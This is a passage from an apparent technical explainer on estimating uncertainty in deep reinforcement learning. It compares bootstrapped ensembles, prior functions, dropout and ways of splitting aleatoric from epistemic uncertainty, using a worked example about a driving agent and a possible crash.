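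With a mask of *p* = 1/2, half of the members miss the single crash in the driving example and estimate 6. The members that keep the crash estimate 4.4 on average, because they keep only about half of the safe trips. The standard deviation across members is about 0.85, close to the 0.78 of full resampling. With *p* = 1/3, two thirds of the members miss the crash, the rest estimate 3.6 on average, and the standard deviation rises to about 1.2, so a sparse mask exaggerates the uncertainty. Replacing the zeros and ones with random counts from a Poisson distribution of mean 1 imitates full resampling most closely, and about 37% of members would then miss the crash.

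To save computation, the members share the layers that process the game screen, then split into ten "heads". At the start of each episode, the agent picks a head at random and follows it until the episode ends. This approximates Thompson sampling, in which an agent chooses actions according to the probability that they are best. Keeping the same head matters when an unfamiliar place is several steps away. If the driving agent switched heads at every junction, it would rarely follow one head's plan long enough to reach a new motorway. Bootstrapped DQN solved long chains of states with the main reward at the far end, where agents that switched heads at every step or took a majority vote of the heads failed.

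On 49 Atari games, Bootstrapped DQN reached human-level scores about 30% faster than DQN on average, although its best scores were similar. The Atari agent performed about as well with every value of *p* that Osband and colleagues tried for the masks, so they set *p* to 1, which gives every head all the data and does no resampling. They suggest that the heads still differed because each started from different random weights and computed its own temporal-difference targets, and that the games were deterministic, so there was no noise for resampling to reveal.

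For that last reason, the result is a poor guide to random environments. If every member trained on the same twenty returns and fitted them well, they would all estimate 5.2 and no longer disagree. In a regression task with noisy data, the same researchers found that resampling was essential for meaningful uncertainty estimates.

### A crash that never happened

If none of the twenty fast trips had ended in a crash, every resample would consist of twenty returns of 6, and every member would learn that driving fast is safe. Their disagreement would be zero, no matter how many members the ensemble had. The Bayesian agent from the earlier example would still have a standard deviation of about 0.69 and give a 6% probability to a crash rate above 12.5%, the threshold above which driving slowly is better.

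Osband and colleagues illustrate the problem in their 2018 paper with eleven data points in a row. The rightmost has the value 5, and the other ten have the value 0. To the right of the data, the ensemble members' predictions vary widely, because some members were trained on resamples that include the 5 and others were not. The members nearly all predict 0 to the left of the data, although there are no data there either.

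The proposed remedy is a prior function, a fixed random network that the researchers add to each member. Member *k* estimates the value of an action as

Q_k(s, a) = f_k(s, a) + p_k(s, a).

Training changes *f_k* but never *p_k*. The temporal-difference loss applies to the sum:

(r + γ max (f_k⁻ + p_k)(s′, a′) − (f_k + p_k)(s, a))²,

where *f_k⁻* is the older copy of the trained network that supplies the target. Where there are plenty of data, *f_k* learns to cancel *p_k* and the members agree. Elsewhere nothing forces the two parts to cancel.

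Suppose two members have priors of −3 and 2 for driving fast on a dry road. After many safe trips, their trained parts settle at 9 and 4, so both members estimate 6. On an icy road, where the agent has never driven, the priors might be −7 and 3. If the trained parts carry over unchanged from the dry road, the estimates are 2 and 7, and this disagreement indicates that the agent lacks experience with ice.

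But prior functions do not solve the original problem on the dry road. After twenty safe trips, well-trained members again agree on 6. A prior function represents ignorance about situations the agent has not tried, but training can erase ignorance about a rare result of a familiar action. Adding Gaussian noise to the returns, as in the linear case, would preserve some of that ignorance. Noise with a standard deviation of 3.49 would keep the disagreement near 0.78 even if every trip had been safe. But someone would have to supply that number, because an agent with twenty identical returns would estimate the noise at zero. Osband and colleagues chose resampling over Gaussian noise for deep networks so that the noise could vary from state to state, but resampling identical returns adds no noise.

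Their experiments do show that priors matter when an agent has seen no reward. In one, the agent had to move a cart to swing a hanging pole upright, with a small penalty for moving. Of the methods tested, only the ensemble with prior functions ever earned a positive return. The agent learned to keep still if the priors were too small, and took longer to unlearn them if they were too large.

### Why not dropout?

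Training ten networks takes a lot of computation, and dropout looks like a substitute that takes less. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a single network during training. If the switching continues when the network makes predictions, the predictions vary, and some researchers treat that variation as a posterior.

Osband and colleagues object that the variation does not shrink as data accumulate. They prove that duplicating a data set any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. Their simplest example is a linear network that estimates a mean μ with *d* units, each of which stays on with probability *p*. Its predictions have a standard deviation of

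μ√((1 − p)/(dp)).

The formula does not include the number of observations. With 100 units, *p* = 0.5 and an estimate of 5.2, the standard deviation is 0.52 whether the agent has made twenty trips or twenty million. An estimate of zero would have a standard deviation of zero, however little the agent knew. The same researchers prove that, when choosing between two actions with slightly different success rates, an agent that explores by dropout keeps picking the worse one at a constant rate for ever.

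They concede that the duplication proof is "somewhat contrived" and that a later version of dropout, which tunes the switching rate from data, helps in the long run. The spread of the standard version still doesn't change with experience as it should. In their tests on chains, dropout also failed to scale to large problems, even after tuning.

### Carrying uncertainty back from later steps

Temporal-difference targets depend on the ensemble's own value estimates, which creates a difficulty that ordinary regression does not have. Suppose the agent in the garage receives a reward of −0.5 for pulling out and then drives fast, with γ = 0.9, and three ensemble members value fast driving at 6, 5.2 and 4.4. If each member computes its own target, they value leaving the garage at 4.9, 4.18 and 3.46, so these values reflect the uncertainty about the drive. If all three use the average as a shared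 target, each learns 4.18, and they agree about leaving the garage even though they still disagree about the drive.

When ensemble members train on the same targets, their disagreement reflects the one-step error, which is how far their predictions are from those targets. It leaves out error in the targets themselves, so it does not measure the error in their estimates of the whole return. Bootstrapped DQN avoids this problem by giving each ensemble member, or head, its own targets.

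Shared targets can even reverse the sign of a safety margin. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, study agents that learn from a fixed data set and practise pessimism, lowering the value of an action when they are uncertain about it. The usual penalty is one standard deviation of the members' estimates. For idealised networks of infinite width, Ghasemipour and colleagues derive the penalty under both schemes. Let d_i be the errors that come from member *i*'s random starting weights, and let B be the matrix that carries errors back from later steps to earlier ones. The penalties are

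independent targets: √E[(B d_i)²]
shared targets: B √E[d_i²].

Independent targets always lower the estimate or leave it unchanged, because a square root cannot be negative. With shared targets, the multiplication by B comes after the square root. B can have negative entries, since raising a network's prediction in one state may lower it in another, so this multiplication can turn the penalty into a bonus. In 221 of 1,000 small simulated problems with linear models, shared targets produced such a bonus for at least one state.

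The difference also appeared in larger tests, where a simulated four-legged robot had to find its way through mazes using recorded data. Agents with pessimistic shared targets failed completely, whether the ensemble had 4 or 64 members. Agents with independent targets beat the best earlier results, although the two programs differed by only two lines of code. The agents collected no data of their own, so the experiments didn't directly test crashes during training, but shared targets would have the same flaw in agents that do collect their own data.

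An alternative is to learn the uncertainty as a quantity in its own right. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, define an uncertainty *u* that obeys a relation much like the one for values. With discounting, it is

u(s, a) = ν(s, a) + γ² E[u(s′, a′)].

The local uncertainty ν(s, a) measures how little the agent knows about the immediate reward and the next state. The discount is squared because *u* is a variance. If the estimate for fast driving has a variance of 0.78², or 0.61, and the garage adds none of its own, the estimate for the garage has a variance of 0.81 × 0.61, or 0.49. Its standard deviation is therefore 0.70, the same as with independent targets.

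O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, *u* is at least as large as the posterior variance of the value, assuming that rewards are bounded and the agent never revisits a state within an episode. They also show why the agent should add variances rather than standard deviations. Suppose one action leads to a single uncertain reward, and another to ten smaller rewards with independent errors and the same total variance. An agent that adds standard deviations overstates the uncertainty of the longer route by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. It would have to take that route ten times as often as the other before the two bonuses were equal.

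In their simplest version, ν is a constant divided by the number of times the agent has tried the action. After twenty safe trips, resampling gives an uncertainty of zero, but this method does not, because the count is twenty whether or not the agent has crashed. The constant still has to be chosen, and in the deep version the researchers tune it.

The deep version estimates the inverse count from the features in the network's last layer and slows training by only about 10%. On 57 Atari games, it raised the median score from 79% of the human level with DQN to 95%, and to 126% when the uncertainty signal spread over 150 steps at a time. O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that deep reinforcement learning breaks several assumptions of the proof, so the deep version is a heuristic.

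### Diverse projection ensembles

Members can also disagree because they represent returns in different ways. Other ensembles of return distributions, such as that of Hoel and colleagues, use only one kind of network. *Diverse Projection Ensembles for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zanger, Böhmer and Spaan, 2023) combines C51, which learns the probabilities of a fixed set of returns, with QR-DQN, which learns returns at fixed cumulative probabilities. The two kinds of network learn similar distributions on familiar inputs but generalise differently away from the data, so their disagreement can indicate that an input is new.

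All members train towards the same target, a mixture of their distributions, so their disagreement measures only one-step error. Zanger and colleagues correct for this with a separate network that learns a bonus *b*:

b(s, a) = w(s, a) + γ E[b(s′, a′)],

where *w* is the average Wasserstein distance between pairs of members. The agent treats disagreement as if it were a reward and learns its discounted sum in the usual way. The justification is the triangle inequality: the distance from an estimate to the distribution that learning would finally reach is at most the distance to its current target, plus γ times the expected distance at the next step. (The full result also multiplies γ by a constant that depends on the projections.)

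Because *b* adds distances rather than variances, it can overstate uncertainty along a chain of independent errors, like the bonuses that O'Donoghue and colleagues criticise. Ensemble members of different kinds may also never learn exactly the same distribution. In the driving example, a QR-DQN with five quantiles always leaves out the crash, while C51 can learn the true distribution. The distance between them stays at 0.05 × 16 = 0.8, as large as the real epistemic uncertainty after twenty trips. More quantiles would remove this gap, and Zanger and colleagues prove bounds on such remaining errors.

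One of their experiments used "deep sea", a grid where the agent finds a reward only by making one exact sequence of moves. Over 10,000 episodes on grids of up to 100 by 100, their agent had, in the median, roughly half as many unrewarded episodes as the rival methods. It used four networks, while Bootstrapped DQN with prior functions used twenty. Ensembles made of C51 alone or QR-DQN alone did worse, and so did a mixed ensemble with independently trained members and no learned bonus. So mixing the members and carrying the uncertainty back both contributed, at least on problems where the agent benefits from finding new states.

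### New problems with priors

Combining prior functions with temporal-difference targets has a cost of its own. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, rearrange the loss to show what the trained part of each member has to learn. In place of the true reward *r*, it faces

r + γp(s′, a′) − p(s, a).

If a member's prior is 2 for leaving the garage and −3 for driving fast, the true reward of −0.5 becomes −0.5 − 2.7 − 2 = −5.2. Because the prior is random, these extra terms act as noise in the reward, and the noise spreads from state to state through the targets.

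They also found that the usual random networks make weak priors. On a regression task with separate clusters of data, the members of a ten-network ensemble agreed closely in the gaps between clusters, even with ordinary prior functions. A driving agent with this problem would make confident predictions about slush after training only on dry roads and ice. Diaz-Bone and colleagues replace the priors with random sums of cosines, whose wavelength determines how quickly uncertainty rises again with distance from the data. Separate networks then learn the reward, cancel the prior and propagate the remaining uncertainty back, so the prior no longer disturbs the reward estimate.

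With cartpole data from a fixed policy, separating the networks made the estimated uncertainty follow the actual errors in the value estimates more closely. In three tests of exploration without rewards, a bootstrapped ensemble with ordinary priors did well in a maze but gained little in the other two, while the new method matched or beat every other method in all three. Each result is an average over five runs, and the method's uncertainty estimates are not guaranteed to be accurate.

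### How many members?

A small ensemble may miss the crash. If one of twenty trips ended in a crash and each member uses a one-half mask, the chance that no member trains on the crash is 6% with four members and 0.1% with ten. Small ensembles also measure disagreement imprecisely. If the members' estimates follow a bell curve, the measured standard deviation is typically off by about 40% with 4 members, 24% with 10 and 9% with 64.

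The benefit of adding ensemble members depends on the task. Osband and colleagues found that a few heads gave most of the gain on the Atari game Breakout, and gains also levelled off early in the 2018 experiments with prior functions. Ghasemipour and colleagues saw no noticeable change between 4 and 64 members on simple walking tasks, but on one of the largest mazes the score rose from 47 to 73.

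They also measured training speed, as a percentage of the speed of a single network:

| Design of the ensemble | 4 members | 64 members |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 64% | 11% |
| Shared network with a small adjustment for each member | 72% | 29% |
| Shared network with separate inputs and outputs | 90% | 61% |
| Shared network with separate final layers | 92% | 88% |

The designs that needed less computation did about as well as the others on the simple tasks but failed on the hard mazes under most settings. Ensemble members that share most of their weights tend to make the same mistakes, and Osband and colleagues also acknowledge that shared layers make their network's heads less diverse.

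However, greater diversity can make each member a worse learner. Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) found in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* that ensemble members that share data can perform significantly worse than an agent trained alone. With ten members taking turns, each generates only about a tenth of the experience it learns from, and networks learn poorly from the results of actions they would not have chosen. A larger replay buffer did not reliably help, and shrinking the ensemble reduced some of its advantages. Lin and colleagues had more success with a method that improves the features the members learn. Voting can also hide the members' poor performance, since the combined policy often beat every individual member in the Atari experiments.

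Zanger (2026), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argues that the quality of the diversity among an ensemble's members matters as well as their number, and develops substitutes for ensemble disagreement that need only one trained model. One of them uses a fixed random network to define an artificial reward for which that network's output is the correct value. A second network learns this value from temporal-difference targets. The two outputs match where the agent has enough experience of an action and everything that follows it. Elsewhere, the gap between them measures the uncertainty about the whole return. Zanger proves that this gap is equivalent to the variance of an ensemble of value networks, but only in the limit of infinitely wide networks. The method also performed well in experiments with ordinary networks that learned several tasks from recorded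 data.

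## Separating the two uncertainties in one agent

A return distribution shows how random the result of an action is, and an ensemble of value networks shows how uncertain the agent is about the mean. To estimate both, an agent can train an ensemble in which every member learns a whole return distribution. For each action, this gives a grid of numbers with a row for each member and a column for each quantile. Spread along a row suggests that the return is random, and disagreement between members down a column suggests that the agent lacks knowledge. Researchers have several ways to reduce this grid to one number for each kind of uncertainty, and these can give very different estimates for the same possible crash.

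### Rows and columns

Clements and colleagues treat quantile learning in QR-DQN as Bayesian inference, where each setting of the network's weights is a hypothesis about the return distribution. They use an asymmetric Laplace likelihood, whose negative logarithm is the quantile regression loss up to scale and a constant, so the weights that minimise the loss also maximise the likelihood. Adding a normal prior on the weights gives a posterior over networks, and the ensemble's members serve as approximate samples from it.

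Let q_ki be the return that member *k* predicts for quantile *i*, and let q̄_i be the average of that prediction over all members. The definitions are

epistemic = the mean over *i* of the variance of q_ki over members
aleatoric = the variance of q̄_i over *i*.

The agent computes the epistemic term by measuring how much the ensemble members' estimates of each quantile differ, then averaging over the quantiles. It computes the aleatoric term by averaging the members' distributions quantile by quantile and taking the variance of the resulting distribution.

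The two terms add up to the variance of all the numbers in the grid. To see why, let m be the mean of the whole grid and split each number's distance from it in two:

q_ki − m = (q_ki − q̄_i) + (q̄_i − m).

Squaring the right-hand side gives two squares and a cross term, 2(q_ki − q̄_i)(q̄_i − m). Within a column, the second bracket is constant and the first averages to zero, so the cross term also averages to zero. The average of the first square is the epistemic term, and the average of the second is the aleatoric term.

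Clements and colleagues also check two extremes. With unlimited data, all members agree and only aleatoric uncertainty remains. With no data, the prior is the same for every quantile, so the averaged quantiles are equal and all the variance is epistemic.

### Two members and one crash

Suppose an ensemble has two members with four quantiles each. For driving fast, member A predicts returns of (−10, 6, 6, 6), which means a 25% risk of a crash and a mean return of 2. Member B predicts (6, 6, 6, 6), which means no risk of a crash and a mean return of 6. The average of the two means is 4, the same as the certain return from driving slowly.

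The two members differ only in the lowest quantile, where their values are −10 and 6. The variance between members is 64 for that quantile and zero for the other three, so the epistemic term, which is the average over the four quantiles, is 64/4 = 16. The aleatoric term is the variance of the averaged quantiles (−2, 6, 6, 6), which is 12. The two terms add up to 28, the variance of all eight numbers.

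Averaging the quantiles moves A's crash halfway towards B's safe trip, so the averaged distribution contains a return of −2, which neither member predicts and no trip can produce. A plain mixture of the two distributions would keep the crash at −10 and give it a probability of 12.5%. The variance of 12 is also a poor forecast of the randomness the agent will eventually face. If A is right, the returns have a variance of 48, and if B is right, they have none, so an agent that thinks both equally likely should expect a variance of 24.

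### The law of total variance

That expected value is the aleatoric term in an older decomposition. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, apply the law of total variance, a standard identity in probability theory:

total variance = (mean of the members' variances) + (variance of the members' means).

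They call the first term aleatoric and the second epistemic. Members A and B have variances of 48 and 0, so the aleatoric term is the average, 24. Their means are 2 and 6, so the epistemic term is the variance of those means, 4. The total is again 28. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review of the field, gives the same split for deep ensembles, whose members differ because they start from different random weights.

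The two decompositions give the same total variance of 28 but classify 12 units of it differently. Those 12 units measure disagreement about the shape of the distribution, after subtracting each member's mean. A's quantiles lie at −12, 4, 4 and 4 from its own mean, and B's all equal its mean, so the variances between the two members at the four quantiles are 36, 4, 4 and 4, which average 12. The other 16 units consist of 12 for the spread of the averaged quantiles and 4 for disagreement about the mean. Clements and colleagues count disagreement about shape as epistemic, while Depeweg and colleagues count it as aleatoric.

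The law of total variance gives a better forecast for members A and B than the definitions of Clements and colleagues, as long as each member describes a realistic possibility. But it fails badly for networks that have not yet learned anything. Suppose an untrained network outputs N quantiles that vary independently, each with variance *v*. The law of total variance assigns *v*/N to epistemic uncertainty and the rest to aleatoric uncertainty. With 50 quantiles, it would attribute 98% of the spread to randomness in the environment, although all of it comes from the networks' random starting weights. The definitions of Clements and colleagues correctly classify all of it as epistemic, provided the ensemble is large. An agent early in training is often closer to this untrained case than to the case of A and B.

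The same 12 units explain why the variance of a single network's quantiles is a biased estimate. An agent that picked A or B at random and used its variance as the aleatoric uncertainty would get 48 or 0. The average is 24, twice the 12 that Clements and colleagues define as correct. In general, the excess equals the disagreement about shape, so it shrinks as the members come to agree. A single network's variance is biased only relative to their definition, and is an unbiased estimate of the aleatoric term in the law of total variance.

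Depeweg and colleagues also give a version that uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. The epistemic part is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. If the only outcomes are crash and no crash, A and B give a total of 0.544 bits, of which 0.406 are aleatoric and 0.138 epistemic. These figures would be the same if a crash returned −1,000, because entropy depends on the probabilities of the outcomes and not on their returns.

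The experiments used the entropy version to decide which data to collect next. One task simulated bounded, noisy movement, in which an agent that crosses one edge returns to the opposite side. Choosing points by epistemic uncertainty led to a better model than choosing by total uncertainty, with a test log-likelihood of 1.18 against 0.57 after 150 rounds. On another task, where epistemic and total uncertainty behaved alike, the two methods gave similar results.

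### Leaving out the shape, or counting it twice

The Ensemble Quantile Networks of Hoel and colleagues use a separate threshold for each kind of uncertainty. The trained agent chooses the action only if the variance of the averaged quantiles and the variance of the members' means are both below their thresholds. Otherwise a backup policy, a cautious rule for stopping before the intersection, takes over. For A and B, the first variance is 12 and the second is 4. Their sum is 16 because neither includes the disagreement about shape.

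The omission does no harm here, because members A and B exceed both thresholds used in one of the driving tests, standard deviations of 1.5 and 1. But suppose one member predicted (−10, 10, 10, 10) and the other (5, 5, 5, 5). Both means are 5, so the epistemic measure is zero, even though one member predicts a crash on a quarter of trips and the other predicts none. The agent would have to rely on the aleatoric threshold to detect the danger.

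Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, uses a third combination to control simulated electricity grids. The epistemic measure is the mean squared Wasserstein distance from each member's distribution to their quantile-by-quantile average, which equals the epistemic term of Clements and colleagues. The aleatoric measure is the mean of the members' variances, as in the law of total variance. For A and B, the epistemic measure is 16 and the aleatoric measure is 24, and both include the disagreement about shape. Zhang derives each measure as a distance from a different ideal state, so the two need not add up to the total variance. An agent that summed them would get 40 when the total variance is 28, but both can still be useful as separate warning signals.

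### Estimating both from two networks

The definitions of Clements and colleagues call for many draws from the posterior, which takes a lot of computation. They propose estimates that need only two networks. If the networks predict quantiles a_i and b_i, the estimates are

epistemic: ½ × the mean over *i* of (a_i − b_i)²
aleatoric: the covariance of a_i and b_i over *i*.

Each network's prediction for a quantile is the posterior average for that quantile plus an error, and the two networks' errors are independent. Subtracting one prediction from the other cancels the average and leaves only the errors, so half the mean squared difference estimates their variance. In the covariance between the two networks' predictions, the independent errors average out over many possible pairs of networks, which leaves the variance of the averaged quantiles. When an agent uses only one network, each error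 is multiplied by itself, and the squares do not average out, which biases the estimate.

For A and B, the squared differences are 256, 0, 0 and 0, so the epistemic estimate is 32. The aleatoric estimate is zero because B's quantiles are all the same and so have zero covariance with A's. The earlier figures of 16 and 12 describe the pair as the whole ensemble, while these estimates describe a larger population from which the pair is a sample.

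Unbiased means right on average. Suppose the posterior really consists of A and B in equal parts, and the agent draws two networks from it independently. There are four equally likely draws:

| Networks drawn | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A and A | 48 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 32 |
| B and A | 0 | 32 |
| B and B | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 12 | 16 |

The averages match the definitions exactly, but no single draw comes close to them. Clements and colleagues prove that the estimates become less noisy as the number of quantiles grows, if errors in different quantiles are uncorrelated. A crash violates that assumption, because with 200 quantiles A would predict −10 for all of the lowest 50 and B would predict 6 for the same 50. The estimates would still be 0 and 32.

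The problem is worse for rare crashes. Suppose two networks train on separate full resamples of twenty fast trips, one of which ended in a crash, and each fits its resample perfectly. Each resample has a 36% chance of omitting the crash. The estimated aleatoric uncertainty is zero if at least one resample omits it, which happens 59% of the time. Both omit it 13% of the time, and then the estimated epistemic uncertainty is zero too.

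Clements and colleagues recognise that correlated errors are a weakness of their method. If both networks overestimate every quantile, their estimates differ little and the agent underestimates its epistemic uncertainty. In a small regression test, a network with 10 units per layer had strongly correlated outputs and gave poor uncertainty estimates. With 100 units per layer, a single network's outputs gave estimates close to those of an ensemble of twenty networks.

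A covariance can also be negative, which leaves the agent with no standard deviation to use. This cannot happen if both networks list their quantiles in ascending order. QR-DQN does not enforce that order, so a program has to sort the quantiles or replace a negative covariance with zero.

### How UA-DQN chooses an action

Clements and colleagues built these estimates into an agent called the uncertainty-aware DQN (UA-DQN), which has three networks. The value network learns quantiles exactly as in QR-DQN. Two auxiliary networks, used only to measure uncertainty, learn from the same targets. These two differ because training pulls each one towards its own random draw from the prior, much as in the linear example of Osband and colleagues.

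In each state, the agent goes through the following steps for every action:

1. It averages the value network's quantiles to get a mean return μ.
2. It computes the aleatoric and epistemic variances from the two auxiliary networks.
3. It subtracts a penalty for risk, replacing μ with μ − λ × (aleatoric standard deviation).
4. It draws a random score from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance β × (epistemic variance).

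The agent then takes the action with the highest score. The constant λ sets how strongly the agent avoids randomness, and β sets how much it explores. An unfamiliar action's scores vary widely, so it sometimes scores highest and the agent tries it. This is a form of Thompson sampling. Once the agent knows an action well, the action's scores stop varying, but the penalty for risk remains.

The choice of decomposition matters a great deal under this rule. Suppose the value network gives fast driving a mean of 4, the average for A and B, and slow driving has a certain return of 4. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.2, both of which appear in the experiments of Clements and colleagues, the agent would drive fast with these probabilities:

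| How the agent measures uncertainty | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Chance of driving fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-network estimators | 0 | 32 | 50% |
| Mean variance of each quantile, variance of averaged quantiles | 12 | 16 | 17% |
| Measures used by Zhang | 24 | 16 | 9% |
| Measures used by Hoel and colleagues | 12 | 4 | 3% |
| Law of total variance | 24 | 4 | 0.3% |

The members' predictions are the same in every row, so the differences in behavior come from how the uncertainty is estimated. With the two-network estimators, the agent treats its uncertainty about the crash as entirely epistemic and drives fast about half the time. With the law of total variance, it treats that uncertainty as mostly aleatoric and almost never drives fast. If B is right, the agent in the last row will take a long time to learn that.

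Both auxiliary networks in UA-DQN learn from the value network's targets, so the epistemic estimate covers only the current step, as is usual with shared targets. Clements and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but argue that the estimate still helps the agent find actions it has rarely tried.

### Falls from a cliff

To test the agent's behaviour during training, Clements and colleagues used a grid of two rows and five columns beside a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for every step and gains 10 for reaching the goal. The short route runs along the ledge, where wind has a 5% chance of blowing the agent off, and has a mean return of 4.8. The longer route is safe and always returns 4. A fall sends the agent back to the start with no added penalty, so the return understates how bad falling would be for a real robot.

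An agent that maximises the mean should therefore take the ledge. An agent that applies the penalty with λ = 0.5 should take the safe route if the standard deviation of the ledge's returns exceeds 1.6, because the penalty is then larger than the 0.8 difference between the means.

The researchers trained four agents that differed only in how they chose actions, repeated the training with 30 random seeds, and counted every fall. From most falls to fewest, the order was:

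1. QR-DQN with epsilon-greedy exploration, which took the ledge and also made random moves.
2. UA-DQN with λ = 0, which took the ledge but explored through its epistemic estimate.
3. UA-DQN with λ = 0.5 and the biased aleatoric estimate from a single network's quantiles.
4. UA-DQN with λ = 0.5 and the two-network aleatoric estimate.

All four agents soon learned to reach the goal, and both risk-averse agents settled on the safe route, so a test of their final policies would have shown no difference between the two. During training, however, the agent with the biased estimate took longer to identify the safe route and fell more often in the meantime.

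An agent that overestimates risk has more accidents, probably because it also overestimates the risk of the safe option. Suppose a driving agent penalizes each action by λ = 0.5 times its standard deviation. It knows fast driving well, and the value of that action after the penalty is 5.2 − 0.5 × 3.49, or about 3.5. It has hardly tried slow driving, and a poorly trained network gives that action a mean of 4 but a spurious standard deviation of 3. The penalty cuts the value of slow driving to 2.5, so the agent keeps driving fast. If the agent correctly classified that spread as epistemic, slow driving would keep its value of 4, and the agent would also explore it.

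The experiment supports the idea that separating the uncertainties can prevent failures during training, but it is very small. The grid has ten squares and one kind of danger, which occurs often enough for the agent to learn about it quickly. The paper plots the falls with 95% confidence intervals but gives no totals in its text. Part of the improvement also came from replacing random exploration, not from the decomposition, because QR-DQN and the risk-neutral UA-DQN both preferred the ledge. Only the comparison between the two risk-averse agents isolates the value of a better aleatoric estimate.

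A larger test used MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, with ten seeds and 5 million steps per run. UA-DQN clearly outscored DQN, QR-DQN and Bootstrapped DQN. At the end of training, 10–20% of its actions were still not the ones with the highest estimated mean. λ was zero throughout, so the experiment tested exploration but not whether the agent avoids danger. Researchers have since also counted the agent's crashes on a simulated highway.

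### Exploring with an explicit ensemble

Most later work that uses the decomposition has aimed at better scores or faster learning. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) replaced the two auxiliary networks with an ensemble of quantile heads on shared lower layers. Its agent adds a multiple of the epistemic standard deviation to each action's mean return, leaves out the aleatoric term, and takes the action with the highest total.

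Jiang and colleagues tested their method on Procgen, a collection of games with randomly generated levels. The agent trains on some levels and then plays others. The same screen can lead to different returns on different levels, and the agent cannot tell which level it is on, so part of its uncertainty is aleatoric, as with the hidden car. An agent that seeks total uncertainty would keep returning to such screens. Exploring by total uncertainty gave significantly worse test scores than exploring by epistemic uncertainty alone. The full method reached almost three times the median score of QR-DQN over five runs. UA-DQN did worse than a simpler version of the ensemble method, which they take as a sign that the ensemble estimates uncertainty better.

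They mistakenly define total uncertainty as the variance of the mean return across the posterior, but their two terms add up to the variance of all the quantiles. For members A and B, the first quantity is 4 and the second is 28. The mistake does not affect the epistemic bonus, because the formulas for the two parts are the same as those of Clements and colleagues. Any ensemble that treats its members as the whole posterior also underestimates epistemic uncertainty on average. With M independent members, the estimate is too low by a fraction 1/M, which is half for two members and a tenth for ten.

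### Choosing which experiences to replay

*Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty to decide which past steps an agent should learn from. Many agents replay a step more often if its temporal-difference error, the gap between target and estimate, is large. A step with a random outcome keeps producing large errors even when the agent has nothing left to learn from it, so it takes up training time.

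Their method, UPER, first adds a term to the epistemic estimate. Members that agree with one another may still all be wrong, so UPER includes the squared distance between the target and the ensemble's mean prediction:

target epistemic uncertainty = (target − mean prediction)² + ensemble disagreement.

UPER then estimates how much the agent would learn from the step. If a belief about a mean has variance E and one new observation has noise of variance A, Bayes' rule reduces the variance of the belief to EA/(E + A). The corresponding fall in entropy is

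½ log(1 + E/A),

and this is the step's priority, with the target epistemic uncertainty as E and the aleatoric uncertainty as A. Dividing by A matters because a noisy observation teaches less. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues found that the epistemic term alone did not work well as a priority. The choice of decomposition matters here too. Leaving out the distance to the target, A and B would give a priority of 0.42 with the variances 16 and 12, but only 0.08 with the 4 and 24 from the law of total variance.

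In a test with five actions that had the same mean reward but different amounts of noise, UPER estimated the means more accurately than replay prioritized by temporal-difference error. Its accuracy was close to that of an ideal rule that knew the true errors. On 57 Atari games, using an ensemble of ten members and three seeds, UPER had a higher median score than QR-DQN and the other baselines. One baseline was the same ensemble with replay prioritized by temporal-difference error, so the ensemble alone does not explain the gain.

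However, including the distance to the target makes the priority partly dependent on noise again. Suppose the driving agent has learned the return distribution of fast driving perfectly, with a mean of 5.2 and a variance of 12.16. A crash has a squared distance of 15.2², or 231, and a priority of 1.50. A safe trip has a squared distance of 0.64 and a priority of 0.026. The crash therefore has 58 times the priority of a safe trip, although the agent has nothing left to learn from either. With temporal-difference errors as priorities, the ratio would be only 19. The five-action test could not reveal this effect because its noise was symmetrical. Frequent replay might help an agent remember a rare crash, but it would also distort the learned crash rate unless the agent gave replayed crashes less weight. Prioritised replay usually makes part of this correction.

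*Uncertainty-Driven Replay Memory for Reinforcement Learning* (Rajakrishnan, Desell and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler rule that stores a second copy of a step when the step's epistemic uncertainty is above a falling threshold. The paper estimates both uncertainties from one network, which outputs the parameters of a distribution over possible means and variances. It computes the epistemic variance by dividing the aleatoric variance by another learned number, ν, so an error in one estimate can carry over to the other.

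UA-DQN served as a baseline on MinAtar, with ten trials per game. It had the best score on Freeway, 56.7 against about 51 for the new method, but fell behind on the other four games. On Space Invaders it scored 78, and the better version of the new method scored 258. The new method stores a second copy of a step only if the step's reward is positive, so a driving agent that used it could store two copies of an unfamiliar safe trip but never two of a crash.

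## Combining both uncertainties in one measure of risk

To choose an action, an agent needs a single score for each one, however it separates its uncertainties. UA-DQN subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean return. Many risk-averse agents instead use the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes. A smaller α makes the agent more cautious.

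### The worst tenth of trips

In the driving example, 5% of fast trips end in a crash. The worst 10% of trips therefore consists of all the crashes and an equal number of safe trips, which gives a CVaR of

(0.05 × (−10) + 0.05 × 6) / 0.1 = −2.

Slow driving returns 4 every time, so its CVaR is 4 at every level. For any α of at least 0.05, the CVaR of fast driving is 6 − 0.8/α. This equals the mean of 5.2 at α = 1 and falls to 4 at α = 0.4, so only agents with an α above 0.4 drive fast. At α = 0.1 it is −2, so an agent with that α drives slowly. A QR-DQN with twenty quantiles can compute this value by averaging its two lowest quantiles, −10 and 6.

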